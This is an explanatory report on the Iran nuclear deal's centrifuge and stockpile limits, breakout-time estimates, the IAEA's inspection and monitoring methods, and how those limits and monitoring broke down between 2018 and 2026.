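Iran could continue research on better centrifuges, but it had to mix the enriched and depleted streams back together, so the tests left it with no enriched uranium. Most of the testing was small in scale, such as a single IR-5 or up to ten linked IR-4s. Starting eight and a half years after Implementation Day, Iran could test up to 30 IR-6s and 30 IR-8s. It could design new models on a computer at any time, but for the first ten years it needed the Joint Commission's approval to build a prototype. Iran, the six powers and the European Union each had a seat on the commission.

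The research rules were a compromise that let Iran gain experience with its best centrifuges during the decade when it could not use them for production. *Iran's Long-Term Centrifuge Enrichment Plan* (2016), from the Institute for Science and International Security, concluded that the rules would slow this work but still allow progress in important areas.

### What could remain at Fordow

Iran did not have to close Fordow, but it agreed to turn the plant into a research centre and to use some of the centrifuges, with Russian help, to produce stable isotopes. These are non-radioactive forms of elements, and they have medical and industrial uses. Centrifuges can separate them in much the same way as they separate uranium isotopes.

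Published summaries differ on how many of the 1,044 centrifuges were to spin. The main text of the deal briefly describes two groups spinning without uranium and four standing idle. Annex I gives the full sequence. Iran and Russia were to convert two groups that had never contained uranium gas, 348 machines in all, for isotope production. Two of the other four groups were to stand idle from the start, and two were to keep spinning empty until the conversion was finished and then stop. In the final arrangement, up to 348 centrifuges would make isotopes and 696 would stand idle.

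Iran had to strip out the rest of Fordow, leaving one of the plant's two wings without centrifuges, pipework or feeding equipment. Albright judged the dismantling there more complete than at Natanz. Perkovich and colleagues expected the limits to make the plant practically useless for producing weapons material for fifteen years. They also pointed out that Iran would keep a deeply protected hall designed for enrichment, which it could use again if the deal broke down.

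Banning all nuclear material at Fordow made the site easier to check than Natanz, where inspectors had to establish how much uranium Iran was enriching and to what level. Any new uranium at Fordow would be a violation, although the IAEA first had to record the traces left by earlier work.

### Surplus machines and replacements

The deal let Iran keep nearly all the centrifuges it took out of service. According to Chin and Lincy, Iran stored about 10,000 IR-1s and 1,000 IR-2ms from the large plant at Natanz on the same site, along with about 2,000 IR-1s from Fordow. The IAEA monitored the stored centrifuges continuously, and the IR-2ms were to stay there for ten years.

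At the Natanz test plant, Iran had to disable one group of IR-1 centrifuges by removing the rotors (the parts that spin) and injecting epoxy resin into the pipes. The negotiators therefore knew how to make centrifuges hard to use again, but they required this for only a small part of the surplus.

The stored IR-1s were spare parts for a machine that often failed. Iran could replace a broken centrifuge only with one of the same type, and only after the IAEA confirmed that the old one had failed. It could not resume making IR-1s until the number in storage had fallen to 500. After that, it could make only enough to replace the average number that broke each month, and could keep no more than 500 in storage.

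Without such a rule, the cap would have been hard to enforce. Iran could have kept making centrifuges in the name of maintenance and built up an uncounted reserve. It could also have used repairs to gradually replace old machines with better ones. The rule still left room for dispute, because Annex I allowed Iran to make parts "consistent" with its enrichment plan without defining the word. By August 2016 the Institute believed that Iran was making, or trying to make, more parts than it needed for repairs.

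### The breakout calculation

A rough estimate of breakout time takes one division:

time in years = SWU needed for one weapon's worth of material ÷ SWU the plant delivers in a year

The Institute put the output of an IR-1 centrifuge at 0.9 to 1.0 SWU a year, so 5,060 of them deliver about 4,500 to 5,060 SWU a year. Chin and Lincy use a figure of about 4,000 SWU for one bomb's worth of material, which the centrifuges would take nine and a half to eleven months to produce. With the 5,000 SWU given in Whitaker's training manual, they would take 12 to 13 months. The figures differ partly because they assume different amounts of uranium per bomb. The Washington Institute notes that a weapon can contain somewhat less than the standard 25 kilograms of uranium-235.

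The division is approximate. It may give too short a time because it leaves out the time needed to rearrange the plant and assumes that every machine works well. But it also starts from natural uranium, ignoring the head start that Iran would get from its stockpile. The 300 kilograms of permitted uranium hexafluoride contain about 200 kilograms of uranium, including about 7.5 kilograms of uranium-235, less than a third of what one weapon needs. By the SWU formula, enriching that stock took about 1,000 SWU, so using it would save the permitted centrifuges a little over two months at most.

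A larger stockpile would have shortened the breakout time much more. Albright calculated that a few hundred extra kilograms of low-enriched uranium would cut it by a few months or more, and that over about 1,200 extra kilograms could bring it below six months. He also expected the permitted centrifuges to produce about 100 kilograms a month. So a year or so of ordinary production could have halved the breakout time even if Iran had stayed within the centrifuge cap. To stay within the stockpile limit, Iran had to dilute its enriched uranium, sell it or stop making it.

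The stockpile limit also accounts for much of the increase in the time Iran would need to enrich enough uranium for one weapon. The Wisconsin Project, a US research group that tracks the spread of nuclear weapons, estimated that the 9,000 centrifuges running in October 2015 could do this in less than two months if they started from low-enriched uranium. Reducing the number to 5,060 and changing nothing else would have lengthened this to about three and a half months at most. To reach a year, Iran also had to give up nearly all its enriched uranium.

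The ban on better centrifuges was equally important. The table below keeps the number of centrifuges at 5,060 and changes only the model. It uses the Institute's output estimates and assumes that one weapon requires 5,000 SWU.

| Model | SWU a year per machine | SWU a year from 5,060 machines | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| IR-1 | 0.9 to 1.0 | About 4,500 to 5,060 | 12 to 13 months |
| IR-2m | 3.7 | About 18,700 | About 3 months |
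| IR-6 | 6.5 | About 32,900 | Under 2 months |
| IR-8 | 13 | About 65,800 | Under 1 month |

The IR-2m figure comes from years of operation at the test plant. The IR-6 figure is less certain, and the last row is largely theoretical because the IR-8 had not enriched any uranium when the Institute made its estimate. The Bipartisan Policy Center worked backward from a breakout time and reached a similar result. Using the US government's 12-month breakout estimate as a baseline, it calculated that a four-week breakout would take about 65,000 IR-1s, 13 times the permitted number. On the Institute's figures, 5,060 IR-8s would have the same capacity.

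### Why some estimates were shorter than a year

The Institute worked with centrifuge specialists at the University of Virginia to calculate the breakout time for the permitted plant. It estimated an average of 12 to 14 months and a worst case of 11 to 12, assuming about 6,000 IR-1s, a stockpile of 300 kilograms and no usable 20 per cent uranium. Albright told the Senate that this confirmed the US government's figure.

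Albright then asked what would happen if Iran also brought back the centrifuges in storage. The official estimate assumed that the IR-2ms would stay in storage, but a government that had decided to make a bomb would have no reason to respect the rest of the deal. He estimated that if Iran reinstalled stored IR-1s at a plausible rate, the breakout time would fall to nine or ten months, which he did not consider a significant change. If it reinstalled the IR-2ms first, the breakout time would fall to six or seven months.

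Albright estimated that each IR-2m produced about 4 SWU a year, so the thousand in storage would add about 4,000 SWU a year to a plant that delivered about 5,000. He thought Iran might have them running within about three months. Some experts suspected that Iran had made as many as 3,000 IR-2ms, which would have shortened the time further.

The government and the Institute roughly agreed on how quickly Iran could reinstall centrifuges. Ernest Moniz, the US energy secretary, had told the Senate that reinstalling them all would take two to three years. Albright calculated that this rate was at least as fast as the one he had used. Their results differed because the official figure left out the stored IR-2m centrifuges.

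Albright's question seems more realistic, but his answer depends on assumptions that nobody could check. Iran had never operated the IR-2ms in the large plant, although it had run one group in the test plant for several years. Albright did not know exactly how much equipment would remain in the halls, or whether the reinstalled machines would work immediately. Removing centrifuges from a monitored store would also have alerted inspectors early. He wanted Iran to dismantle the IR-2ms so that they would be difficult or impossible to use again, and in the meantime he told the senators that the discrepancy needed further study.

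A study published on an Iranian website, apparently with some official backing, estimated that Iran would need much longer, at least 18 months, to make the material for one weapon. Albright and Stricker rejected that figure in *Iranian Breakout Study Drastically Overestimates Time to Nuclear Weapon*.

### The dispute over expiry dates

The main limits were temporary, and critics objected to this before the final text existed. In April 2015 BICOM, a British group that campaigns for Israel, objected that most of the restrictions would expire after 10 to 15 years, and that Iran could then expand its nuclear program until its breakout time was almost zero. PBS reported that month that critics in Washington and Tehran, along with the Israeli and Saudi governments, were also likely to oppose the outline deal.

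The deal allowed Iran's enrichment programme to grow, and in the preface Iran anticipated a gradual move towards a commercial programme. Details for the years after the tenth were in a separate plan, which Iran gave to the IAEA but the parties did not publish. The Associated Press obtained a copy in July 2016, and the Institute described it section by section the following month.

Under the plan, Iran would start to replace its IR-1s in year 11. By the end of year 13, in January 2029, it could have between 2,500 and 3,500 IR-2ms or IR-4s, depending on their measured output. Iran could install 3,500 if each machine delivered 3.6 SWU a year or less, and 2,500 if each delivered 5 or more. Between those values, the number would fall as output rose, so that the total stayed close to 12,500 SWU a year. The parties could adjust the number every eight months as new measurements came in.

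Unlike the cap at Natanz in the first ten years, this one limited the plant's total capacity and used the number of machines only to express it, much as a cap in H100-equivalents would for AI chips. The Institute found a gap in the formula, because the allowed number of machines stopped falling at 2,500. If Iran raised the output of each machine to 6 SWU a year, it could have 15,000 SWU a year and still comply with the plan.

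With one group of IR-6s and one of IR-8s added, the Institute expected capacity to reach about 14,600 SWU a year by the end of year 13, roughly three times that of the 5,060 IR-1s. It divided the official breakout time of 12 months by three to get four months. American and European officials had earlier led it to expect about six. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies' *Iran’s Breakout Time Drops Below Administration Benchmarks* used the leaked plan to estimate a breakout time of a few weeks or less. The capacity allowed up to year 13 does not support so short a time, though a larger expansion afterwards could.

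The plan contained no further limits after year 13. The Institute reported that Iran intended to reach 100,000 SWU a year quickly. In October 2015, Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, called for 190,000 SWU within 15 years. Chin and Lincy calculated that a plant of that size could make enough material for about 47 weapons a year. Its breakout time would be very short, but its civilian purpose would be more believable because it would be the first Iranian plant large enough to supply a power reactor.

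The limits on stockpile, enrichment level and location would still have applied until the end of year 15. Albright expected the breakout time to shrink to a few days once they lapsed, and The Iran Primer's *Iran's Nuclear Program* put it at days or weeks. Albright warned that Iran might then make enough material for one or two weapons before inspectors realised.

Albright took no position on whether Congress should support the deal, but he doubted that the United States would have as much influence over Iran in ten years. He compared the deal with the 1994 deal between the United States and North Korea. Ten years after that deal, North Korea had renounced it and was building nuclear weapons, and the United States was badly placed to stop it. The comparison is a fair warning about relying on future leverage, but it is only one case, and the North Korean deal broke down before it was fully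 carried out.

Defenders of the Iran deal compared it with what would probably happen without one. Iran had 19,000 centrifuges and could have added more, and no agreement in force set a permanent cap. Perkovich and colleagues gave no overall verdict, but they counted avoiding "much-worse alternatives", including war, among the deal's benefits. *The Iran nuclear deal*, a summary by the European Council on Foreign Relations, claimed that an overwhelming number of experts considered the terms the most reasonable and durable way to stop Iran from making a weapon undetected.

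Defenders of the deal also replied that not everything would lapse. Iran would remain bound by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which forbids it to acquire nuclear weapons, and the deal gave inspectors access to centrifuge parts for 20 years and to uranium production for 25. But these obligations would have let inspectors monitor the programme without limiting its size. Perkovich and colleagues noted that Iran had to seek ratification of its wider inspection agreement after eight years but did not have to bring it into force.

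The two sides accepted many of the same facts about the timetable but disagreed, mainly about whether more pressure could have won permanent limits and what another ten to fifteen years would bring. Albright himself thought that any serious attempt to build a weapon during the first ten years would be slow and detectable. Iran had spent the previous decade expanding its programme under sanctions, so the defenders had reason to doubt that a permanent cap was achievable. The critics were right that the plan led to a programme that could outrun inspectors. The argument remained unsettled because the United States left the deal in 2018, well before the main limits were due to expire.

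### A site limit that was also a national limit

The deal limited Natanz to 5,060 centrifuges, and this worked as a ceiling for all of Iran because, for fifteen years, Iran was to enrich uranium only there. Annex I also required Iran to install centrifuges only at locations named in the annex and to manufacture them only for permitted purposes. The deal therefore barred Iran from building a second plant of the same size or keeping surplus centrifuges ready in a warehouse of its choosing.

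The cap on Natanz limited Iran's total enrichment capacity only because the same agreement allowed just one enrichment site. If the negotiators had limited each plant to 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges without limiting the number of plants, Iran could have doubled its capacity by opening a second. Two such plants would have cut the estimated breakout time from about a year to about six months, and four would have cut it to about three months, the same as before the deal.

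## How inspectors checked the centrifuge limits, 1983 to 2018

Under the limits on Iran, inspectors had to confirm that Natanz and Fordow stayed within the agreed numbers and to look for signs of a plant that Iran had not declared. For the first task, the IAEA could use methods it had worked out with the owners of centrifuge plants more than thirty years earlier.

### Short-notice visits to centrifuge halls

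Inspectors can most directly check whether a centrifuge plant is making weapons material by looking inside the centrifuge hall. But the design of the machines is a commercial secret, and it would also help another state build a plant. Walker (2017), in *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project*, reports that disagreements, above all over access to sensitive areas, delayed a common inspection method for more than a decade. In the early 1980s, Australia, Japan, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom, the United States and West Germany negotiated one with the IAEA and Euratom, the European Community's nuclear inspectorate. This effort, called the Hexapartite Safeguards Project, finished in 1983.

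Some of the hardest bargaining was between Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands, which ran a joint enrichment business under a treaty. They spent the project's first year struggling to agree on a common position. By late 1981 the British and West Germans feared that the Dutch would settle the inspection terms for the plant at Almelo on their own. Walker accepts that the partnership slowed the talks, but thinks keeping it together was worth more than a separate Dutch agreement.

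The negotiators settled on a method called limited-frequency unannounced access. Inspectors do most of their work outside the centrifuge hall, where they weigh and test cylinders of uranium hexafluoride. They enter the hall itself on dates the operator cannot predict. *Safeguards Guidance Document for Designers of Commercial Nuclear Facilities* (Durst, McGinnis and colleagues, 2009) puts the usual number at 4 to 14 visits a year, with entry within two hours of notifying the national authorities. That gives the operator enough time to cover a display or close a casing, but far too little to reconnect a cascade and hide the evidence.

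Inside the hall, inspectors compare the equipment with reference photographs. They look for unreported equipment for adding or removing uranium, and for new pipes that connect cascades in series, since an operator could use either to make weapons material. They can also measure the enrichment of the gas through the pipe walls, and they can wipe surfaces to check for traces of highly enriched uranium. They do not need to see the rotors, bearings or other parts inside the casings. The photographs are sensitive too, so they stay at the plant in a container sealed by both the IAEA and the national authorities.

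Inspectors must also know the size of the plant. They check the design during construction, sometimes every month, and review it at least once a year afterwards. In newer plants they record the layout with a 3D laser scanner, which makes later changes easier to spot. Durst and colleagues advise designers to let inspectors walk the centrifuge hall from end to end and to avoid basements or other hidden spaces next to it.

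Outside the hall, inspectors check stocks of material much as inspectors do at chemical facilities. They visit every month to compare the operator's records with the cylinders, and once a year they verify the whole inventory, which may take ten people five days at a large plant. They investigate further if the amount of uranium-235 unaccounted for approaches 75 kilograms. The agency aims to detect the loss of that much uranium-235 in low-enriched or natural uranium within a year.

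This threshold is the same for every plant, so accounting becomes harder as plants grow. A plant with a capacity of 100,000 SWU that makes reactor fuel takes in about 1,100 kilograms of uranium-235 a year, so 75 kilograms is almost 7 per cent of it. At a plant ten times as large, it is less than 1 per cent, and small measurement errors could hide it. A plant of 5,000 SWU, about the size the JCPOA allowed at Natanz, takes in less than 75 kilograms a year. A capacity cap therefore made accounting easier, as well as lengthening the breakout time.

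The Hexapartite method has two main weaknesses. Inspectors visit the hall 4 to 14 times a year, so the average gap between visits is 26 to 91 days, which can be longer than the month within which the IAEA aims to detect the production of one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium. A large plant could also produce that amount from reactor-grade uranium in little more than a week once the operator had rearranged the plant.

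Under this method, the IAEA also does not measure how much each centrifuge can enrich, a gap that critics pointed out, according to Squassoni and Fite in *Brazil as Litmus Test*. An operator could understate the plant's capacity, bring in uranium that inspectors did not know about, and use the spare capacity to make extra low-enriched uranium, while the cylinders that inspectors saw still matched the records.

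### The panels at Resende

In April 2004, IAEA inspectors visited a centrifuge plant that Brazil was preparing to open at Resende, near Rio de Janeiro. Brazilian officials kept them from seeing many of the centrifuge components, according to the Arms Control Association. Brazil offered to let them test the surrounding area and the uranium entering and leaving the plant. The IAEA also wanted a better view of the centrifuges, because testing the uranium as it entered and left would not show whether someone had changed the pipes inside.

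Brazil said its centrifuges were up to 30 per cent more efficient than earlier designs and that competitors could learn from seeing them. Squassoni and Fite report that the secret was an unusual arrangement of two magnetic bearings, and that Brazil feared two hours would not be enough to cover it. Some critics doubted the design's value because Urenco, the European enrichment company, had reportedly tried something similar and dropped it.

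In October Brazil let inspectors see the pipes and valves but kept other parts behind panels. Brazil and the IAEA reached an agreement in principle the following month, and the agency's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, said the deal would allow "credible inspections" while protecting commercial secrets, according to the Arms Control Association's *Brazil, IAEA Reach Inspection Agreement* (2005). Brazil could cover the bearings in the first four cascades, but it had to redesign the casings for later ones. The agreement also provided for extra containment and surveillance, such as seals and cameras, where uranium gas entered and left the cascades.

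The compromise worked because the two sides mostly cared about different parts of the machine. Inspectors need to know how the cascades connect, which the pipes and valves show, while the commercial secret was in the bearings. The IAEA also had some leverage, because Brazil needed an approved inspection plan before it could put uranium in the plant. According to Morrison's *Brazil’s Nuclear Ambitions, Past and Present*, the plant formally opened in May 2006.

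The Wisconsin Project's *Brazil's Nuclear Puzzle* argued that Brazil was more likely hiding where the design came from than protecting trade secrets, and pointed to evidence that a former employee of a German centrifuge firm had helped Brazil. Brazilian officials said the technology was entirely their own. The panels made the design's origin harder to establish, but that was a separate question from whether the plant was making weapons material, which requires the same pipework whether the centrifuges are copied or original.

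### What the JCPOA added at Natanz and Fordow

Counting the centrifuges was the simplest way to check the cap at Natanz. The E3/EU+3 and Iran agreed that the 5,060 centrifuges would stay in their existing layout, in no more than 30 cascades. Inspectors could therefore check one cascade of about 170 machines at a time, and an extra row would be easy to notice. They also needed to know which model they were counting, so the parties committed to agreeing on a standard description of each of Iran's eight types.

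Counting centrifuges does not show how much uranium they enrich, so the parties also committed to agreeing on a way to measure the performance of three models, the IR-1, IR-2m and IR-4. This partly addressed the weakness critics had found in the Hexapartite method, although counting the centrifuges at Natanz still could not reveal any located elsewhere.

Inspectors used seals and cameras to track the surplus centrifuges stored at Natanz, and the pipes and electrical equipment that Iran had removed with them. Inspectors must examine a traditional metal seal to find out whether someone has opened the container. An electronic seal can transmit its condition to inspectors elsewhere on the site, and a camera can show who opened the container and what they took. Together, these tools provide continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of where each item is.

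Seals and cameras can reveal that someone has removed a stored centrifuge, but they cannot prevent it. They also cover only the machines that were originally in storage. If a seal breaks or a camera fails, inspectors have to check the items again, and they may not be able to determine from a recount what happened in the meantime. Durst and colleagues note that workers at commercial plants sometimes damage or remove seals by accident, so operators train staff to recognise the seals and may fit protective covers.

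The JCPOA also allowed the IAEA to install online monitors on the pipes that carry enriched gas. Uranium-235 gives off gamma rays of a known energy, so a detector can estimate how much of it is in the pipe. The pressure and temperature of the gas indicate the total amount of uranium, and the ratio of uranium-235 to that total gives the enrichment. With such a monitor, inspectors can detect enrichment above 3.67 per cent without waiting for a laboratory to analyse a sample. Durst and colleagues wrote in 2009 that an earlier continuous monitor had seen little use in the field.

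An online monitor measures only the gas in the pipe where inspectors install it. It would miss gas that operators drew off upstream or sent through a new line. Its enrichment reading is a concentration, not a quantity, so it would stay normal if Iran made too much uranium at the permitted level. To check the stockpile limit, inspectors still had to weigh the cylinders.

Daily access helped cover these gaps. Inspectors could ask every day to enter any part of the two Natanz plants or of Fordow. They could therefore expect to notice new pipes within a day or so, whereas the Hexapartite method might have taken weeks.

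Access on this scale required staff who could enter the country without delay. Iran agreed to issue long-term visas, provide working space at its nuclear sites and accept 130 to 150 designated inspectors within nine months. It also agreed that it would generally accept inspectors from countries with which it had diplomatic relations. The United States was not one of them, so Iran had no obligation to admit Americans.

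### Checks along the supply chain

Daily visits to Natanz would not have revealed a second plant. To make one weapon's worth of material a year, such a plant would need about 5,000 SWU of capacity (around 5,000 IR-1s, 1,350 IR-2ms or 770 IR-6s) and about five and a half tonnes of natural uranium. Even if inspectors never found the building, they might have noticed that centrifuge parts or uranium had gone missing.

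Monitoring of centrifuge parts concentrated on rotor tubes and bellows, the flexible sections that join tubes in longer centrifuges. Iran had to give the IAEA an initial inventory of all these parts and report every change, and inspectors could count and number each one. Iran also had to declare the workshops and the machines that shape the tubes, such as flow-forming and filament-winding machines, and let the agency monitor that equipment continuously.

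This made it hard to take newly made rotors out of a declared workshop unnoticed. It gave less protection against rotors that Iran had left out of the first inventory or made in an undeclared workshop. The problem would grow as centrifuges improved, since a secret plant would need less than a sixth as many IR-6s as IR-1s.

The IAEA also followed the uranium from the start of the process. Mills turn ore into a powder called uranium ore concentrate, which conversion plants make into uranium hexafluoride. Iran agreed to let inspectors verify how much concentrate it produced or bought and confirm that all of it went to the conversion plant at Isfahan or any other it might build. Ordinary safeguards had left a gap at this stage because they require detailed accounting only once the uranium is purer. The new rule also made the other weakness critics had found in the Hexapartite method harder to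 exploit, because an operator needs uranium that inspectors do not know about to use spare capacity secretly.

The check would not detect a hidden stock from before 2016 or smuggled uranium. The quantities at risk were also small compared with Iran's declared holdings. Five and a half tonnes is about 1.5 per cent of the natural uranium in its declared hexafluoride stock, so inspectors had to account carefully for that stock as well.

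The deal created a procurement channel for equipment from abroad, which required Iran to get approval before buying certain goods that have both nuclear and ordinary uses. Buying a listed item outside the channel was itself a violation, so investigators who discovered an unapproved purchase of special steel or vacuum pumps did not have to prove what the buyer intended. The channel did not expose smugglers who never applied for approval, or anything that Iran could make for itself.

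The Additional Protocol, an agreement that supplements a state's basic safeguards agreement, combined these checks. A state that applies it must declare its uranium mines, centrifuge workshops, nuclear research and trade in specialised equipment, even when these involve no nuclear material. Inspectors can compare the declarations with each other and visit places to resolve inconsistencies. They give 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours if they are already at the nuclear site. The state can protect secrets through managed access, but must still let inspectors do their job.

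Iran also accepted modified Code 3.1, a rule on new plants. The IAEA's *International Safeguards in the Design of Enrichment Plants* explains that a state must send preliminary design information as soon as it decides to build a nuclear facility. Building an undeclared hall would therefore have been a violation even before any centrifuge or uranium arrived.

Each check could miss something, but someone building a secret plant would have to get past several of them. Suppose that inspectors had a 30 per cent chance of noticing missing uranium, the same chance of noticing missing rotors, and the same again of noticing illegal purchases. If the three chances were independent, the probability of catching at least one would be:

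1 − 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 66 per cent

The 30 per cent is only an illustration, and in practice the chances would not be fully independent. A government that had set aside both uranium and rotors before the first inventories could have avoided two of the checks at once. The checks were much better at detecting new diversions than at finding anything Iran had already hidden.

They also ended at different times:

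| Practice | Duration |
|---|---|
| Procurement channel | 10 years |
| Daily access to Natanz and Fordow | 15 years |
| Continuous monitoring of stored centrifuges | 15 years |
| Online enrichment monitors and electronic seals | 15 years or longer |
| Time-limited procedure for disputed access | 15 years |
| Monitoring of rotor tubes and bellows | 20 years |
| Monitoring of uranium ore concentrate | 25 years |
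| Modified Code 3.1 | As long as Iran's safeguards agreement is in force |
| Additional Protocol | No end date, but provisional until Iran ratified it |

Inspectors were to monitor rotors for ten years after the cap on centrifuges at Natanz ended, so they would still have known how many rotors Iran was making once it was allowed to make many more. The Arms Control Association (2021) describes the Additional Protocol as a permanent requirement, but this overstates Iran's commitment because Iran did not have to ratify it.

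### The 24-day procedure and military sites

If the IAEA suspected nuclear work at a place Iran had not declared, under Annex I it would first tell Iran the basis for its concern and ask for an explanation. If the answer did not satisfy it, the agency could request access in writing, and Iran could propose another way of settling the matter. If the two sides had not reached a satisfactory arrangement within 14 days of the request, the Joint Commission had up to 7 days to decide what Iran must do. Iran then had 3 days to do it, so the process could take up to 24 days from the request for access.

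The commission could decide a dispute over access with five of its eight votes, so the United States, Britain, France, Germany and the European Union could outvote Iran, Russia and China. Nobody could force Iran to let inspectors in, but if it refused, the other parties could seek the return of UN sanctions.

Critics of the deal argued that 24 days was long enough to clean up a site. The Chemical Weapons Convention's rules for challenge inspections set a shorter limit, a delay of at most about five days after the minimum notice. Iran's 24 days also began only after an exchange of questions and answers that had no deadline. By explaining its concerns, the IAEA might also show Iran which building to clean first.

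The Arms Control Association replied that Iran was very unlikely to remove all traces of nuclear material in 24 days, and that inspectors would detect any attempt. The procedure also kept the Additional Protocol's much shorter notice periods for visits, so the 24-day limit applied only to settling disputes.

This reply is convincing for an enrichment plant, which is large and likely to leave uranium particles on floors and in ducts, but weaker for work that involves no uranium. Annex I also banned computer models of nuclear explosions, certain detonation systems and special high-speed cameras that could help design a bomb. Someone could wipe a computer or move a camera in an afternoon. The annex required monitoring of some of this equipment if the Joint Commission approved it for other uses, but it set out no separate method for finding secret work.

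The other main objection concerned military sites, where a government would probably hide a weapons project. Under Annex I, requests for access had to be kept to the minimum necessary and could not be "aimed at interfering with Iranian military or other national security activities". Critics feared that Iran would use this language to refuse inspections, or that the IAEA would not ask for them, to avoid a confrontation.

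Defenders answered, correctly, that the deal legally exempted no site. Inspectors could ask to enter a military base, but only if they had specific concerns about nuclear material or activities there, and the same 24-day procedure applied. The IAEA therefore could not inspect bases routinely, and it depended partly on intelligence from other governments to know where to look.

### The record from 2016 to 2018

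The monitoring began in January 2016. According to the Arms Control Association, the IAEA's regular reports indicated that Iran was complying before the United States left the deal in May 2018 and for a year afterwards. US officials also confirmed this regularly. The association campaigned for the deal, but Mike Pompeo, who opposed it and was President Trump's choice for secretary of state, also told senators a month before the withdrawal that he had seen no evidence of Iranian non-compliance.

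The IAEA published less detail than outside analysts wanted. While Iran was fully implementing the deal, the agency reported that the stock of enriched uranium was below 300 kilograms, but not how far below. Governments could ask for more detail, but independent researchers could not tell whether Iran was well below the limit or always close to it.

These reports are good evidence that Iran kept to the limits at the places inspectors could see. They are weaker evidence that the system would have caught serious cheating, because a government that complies does not test the system. The clearest breach in these years was a minor, open one over heavy water, which inspectors measured easily and the parties then argued about.

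### The heavy-water dispute

Heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, lets some reactors run on natural uranium. These reactors can be good sources of plutonium for weapons, so the JCPOA limited how much heavy water Iran could keep and allowed inspectors to check the stock and visit the plant that made it.

In 2016 Iran exceeded 130 tonnes of heavy water and argued that the figure was only a guideline. The text gave Iran some grounds for this because it presented the figure as an estimate. Annex I required Iran to make heavy water beyond its needs "available for export", and those needs were "estimated to be 130 metric tonnes" until the rebuilt Arak reactor began operating. The clause on enriched uranium was much firmer; it limited the stockpile to "no more than 300 kg".

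The export requirement was vague too. Iran had to offer its surplus heavy water for sale, but the annex set no deadline for it to leave the country and included no provision for what would happen if nobody bought it. Iran could keep producing heavy water, offer the excess for sale and claim to have met the requirement while its stock grew.

The IAEA detected the excess quickly, but its inspectors had no authority to decide whether 130 tonnes was a limit or a forecast. The Joint Commission clarified that the limit was binding. The Arms Control Association counts this as a success for both the monitoring and the procedure for settling disputes. It was, but the parties would have had less to settle if the drafters had explicitly set a maximum that applied at all times and a deadline for removing any excess.

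## How the limits and the monitoring ended, 2018 to 2026

The United States left the JCPOA in 2018, Iran openly exceeded the deal's limits from 2019, and from 2021 inspectors lost track first of Iran's centrifuges and then of its enriched uranium. Better monitoring could not have prevented the withdrawal or the open breaches, and could have prevented only part of the loss of information.

### The American withdrawal

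In May 2018 President Trump took the United States out of the deal and reimposed the sanctions it had waived. His objections included the expiry dates. Inspectors were still reporting that Iran was within the limits, so he was not responding to a violation they had missed. According to the Arms Control Association, US intelligence agencies still judged in January 2019 that Iran's compliance had lengthened its breakout time from a few months to about a year.

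The deal had a procedure for restoring UN sanctions if Iran broke its commitments, but no similar way to enforce the United States' commitments. Iran's main remedy was to stop complying, and the text recorded its position that renewed sanctions would be grounds for doing so. Iran waited a year, and in May 2019 it announced that it would exceed certain limits unless it received sanctions relief.

### Iran's open breaches

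Iran exceeded the limits in stages. It usually announced each step, and IAEA inspectors then measured the result.

| Date | Step | Limit under the deal |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Stock of enriched uranium passes the limit | 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride |
| July 2019 | Enrichment rises to about 4.5 per cent | 3.67 per cent |
| September 2019 | Advanced centrifuges begin to accumulate enriched uranium | No accumulation from research machines |
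| November 2019 | Enrichment resumes at Fordow | No enrichment at Fordow |
| November 2020 | IR-2m centrifuges begin enriching in the large plant at Natanz | IR-1s only |
| January 2021 | Enrichment to 20 per cent at Fordow | 3.67 per cent, at Natanz only |
| April 2021 | Enrichment to 60 per cent at Natanz | 3.67 per cent |

The ban on enrichment at Fordow was meant to last fifteen years but lasted less than four. Iran had kept the hall and more than a thousand centrifuges there, so it did not have to build a new plant. It also still had the thousand or so IR-2m centrifuges that had been put in storage. Dismantling them, as Albright had urged, would have slowed Iran's return to enrichment even after the deal collapsed. According to the Arms Control Association, the breakout time had fallen to three or four months by December 2020.

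Inspectors still had regular access to the enrichment plants under Iran's ordinary safeguards agreement. On 21 January 2023 they arrived at Fordow unannounced and found that Iran had changed the connections between two cascades of IR-6s without declaring it (Asharq Al-Awsat, *IAEA Report Chides Iran for Undeclared Change to Fordow Uranium Enrichment Set-up*). Samples taken there the next day contained particles enriched to 83.7 per cent, which Iran attributed to unintended fluctuations. The inspection shows that checking pipework could still reveal misuse of a declared plant years after the deal had begun to fail.

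Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent grew from about 62 kilograms in late 2022 to 128 a year later and 182 in late 2024, according to the IAEA's quarterly reports. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) gives a figure of 440.9 kilograms for 13 June 2025. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms of that and estimated the rest. Iran's total stock of enriched uranium was 9,874.9 kilograms, almost fifty times what the deal allowed.

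By the SWU formula, turning uranium enriched to 60 per cent into one significant quantity of weapons material takes about 60 SWU, if the waste contains 20 per cent uranium-235. Starting from natural uranium takes about 5,000. The 5,060 IR-1s permitted at Natanz could have done the 60 SWU of work in less than a week, not counting the time needed to rearrange them. Once Iran had a stock of 60 per cent uranium, even a return to the original centrifuge cap would have done little to lengthen its breakout time.

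Other governments already knew about all of this, so more inspectors or better instruments would not have prevented it. Their difficulty was deciding how to respond. Britain, France and Germany started the deal's dispute procedure in January 2020 but did not trigger the return of UN sanctions until August 2025. Iran's gradual approach probably made a firm response harder, because no single step looked like a rush to a bomb.

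### Losing count of the centrifuges

In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol and modified Code 3.1, and ended the extra monitoring it had accepted under the JCPOA. The IAEA reports that its inspectors have had no access since then to the workshops where Iran makes centrifuge parts and assembles and tests the machines. They could still count the centrifuges installed at Natanz and Fordow, but not those that Iran had made and kept elsewhere.

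For the next sixteen months some cameras kept recording, but Iran kept the recordings and said it would release them only if it got sanctions relief. In September 2021 Western governments dropped a planned IAEA resolution against Iran after it agreed to extend some of the monitoring, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *France Says IAEA Governors Must Help Send Strong Message to Iran*. In June 2022, after the agency's board passed a resolution criticizing Iran, Iran removed 27 cameras and other equipment installed for the deal.

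Putting the cameras back would not restore the missing record. To know how many centrifuges Iran has, inspectors need three figures:

centrifuges today = number at the last full count + made since − broken or destroyed since

A camera installed today cannot show what a workshop made in the years when nobody was watching. Inspectors could count every centrifuge that Iran showed them, but they would not know how many to expect. A broken seal on a store of known contents is easier to deal with, because inspectors can compare a new count with the old list.

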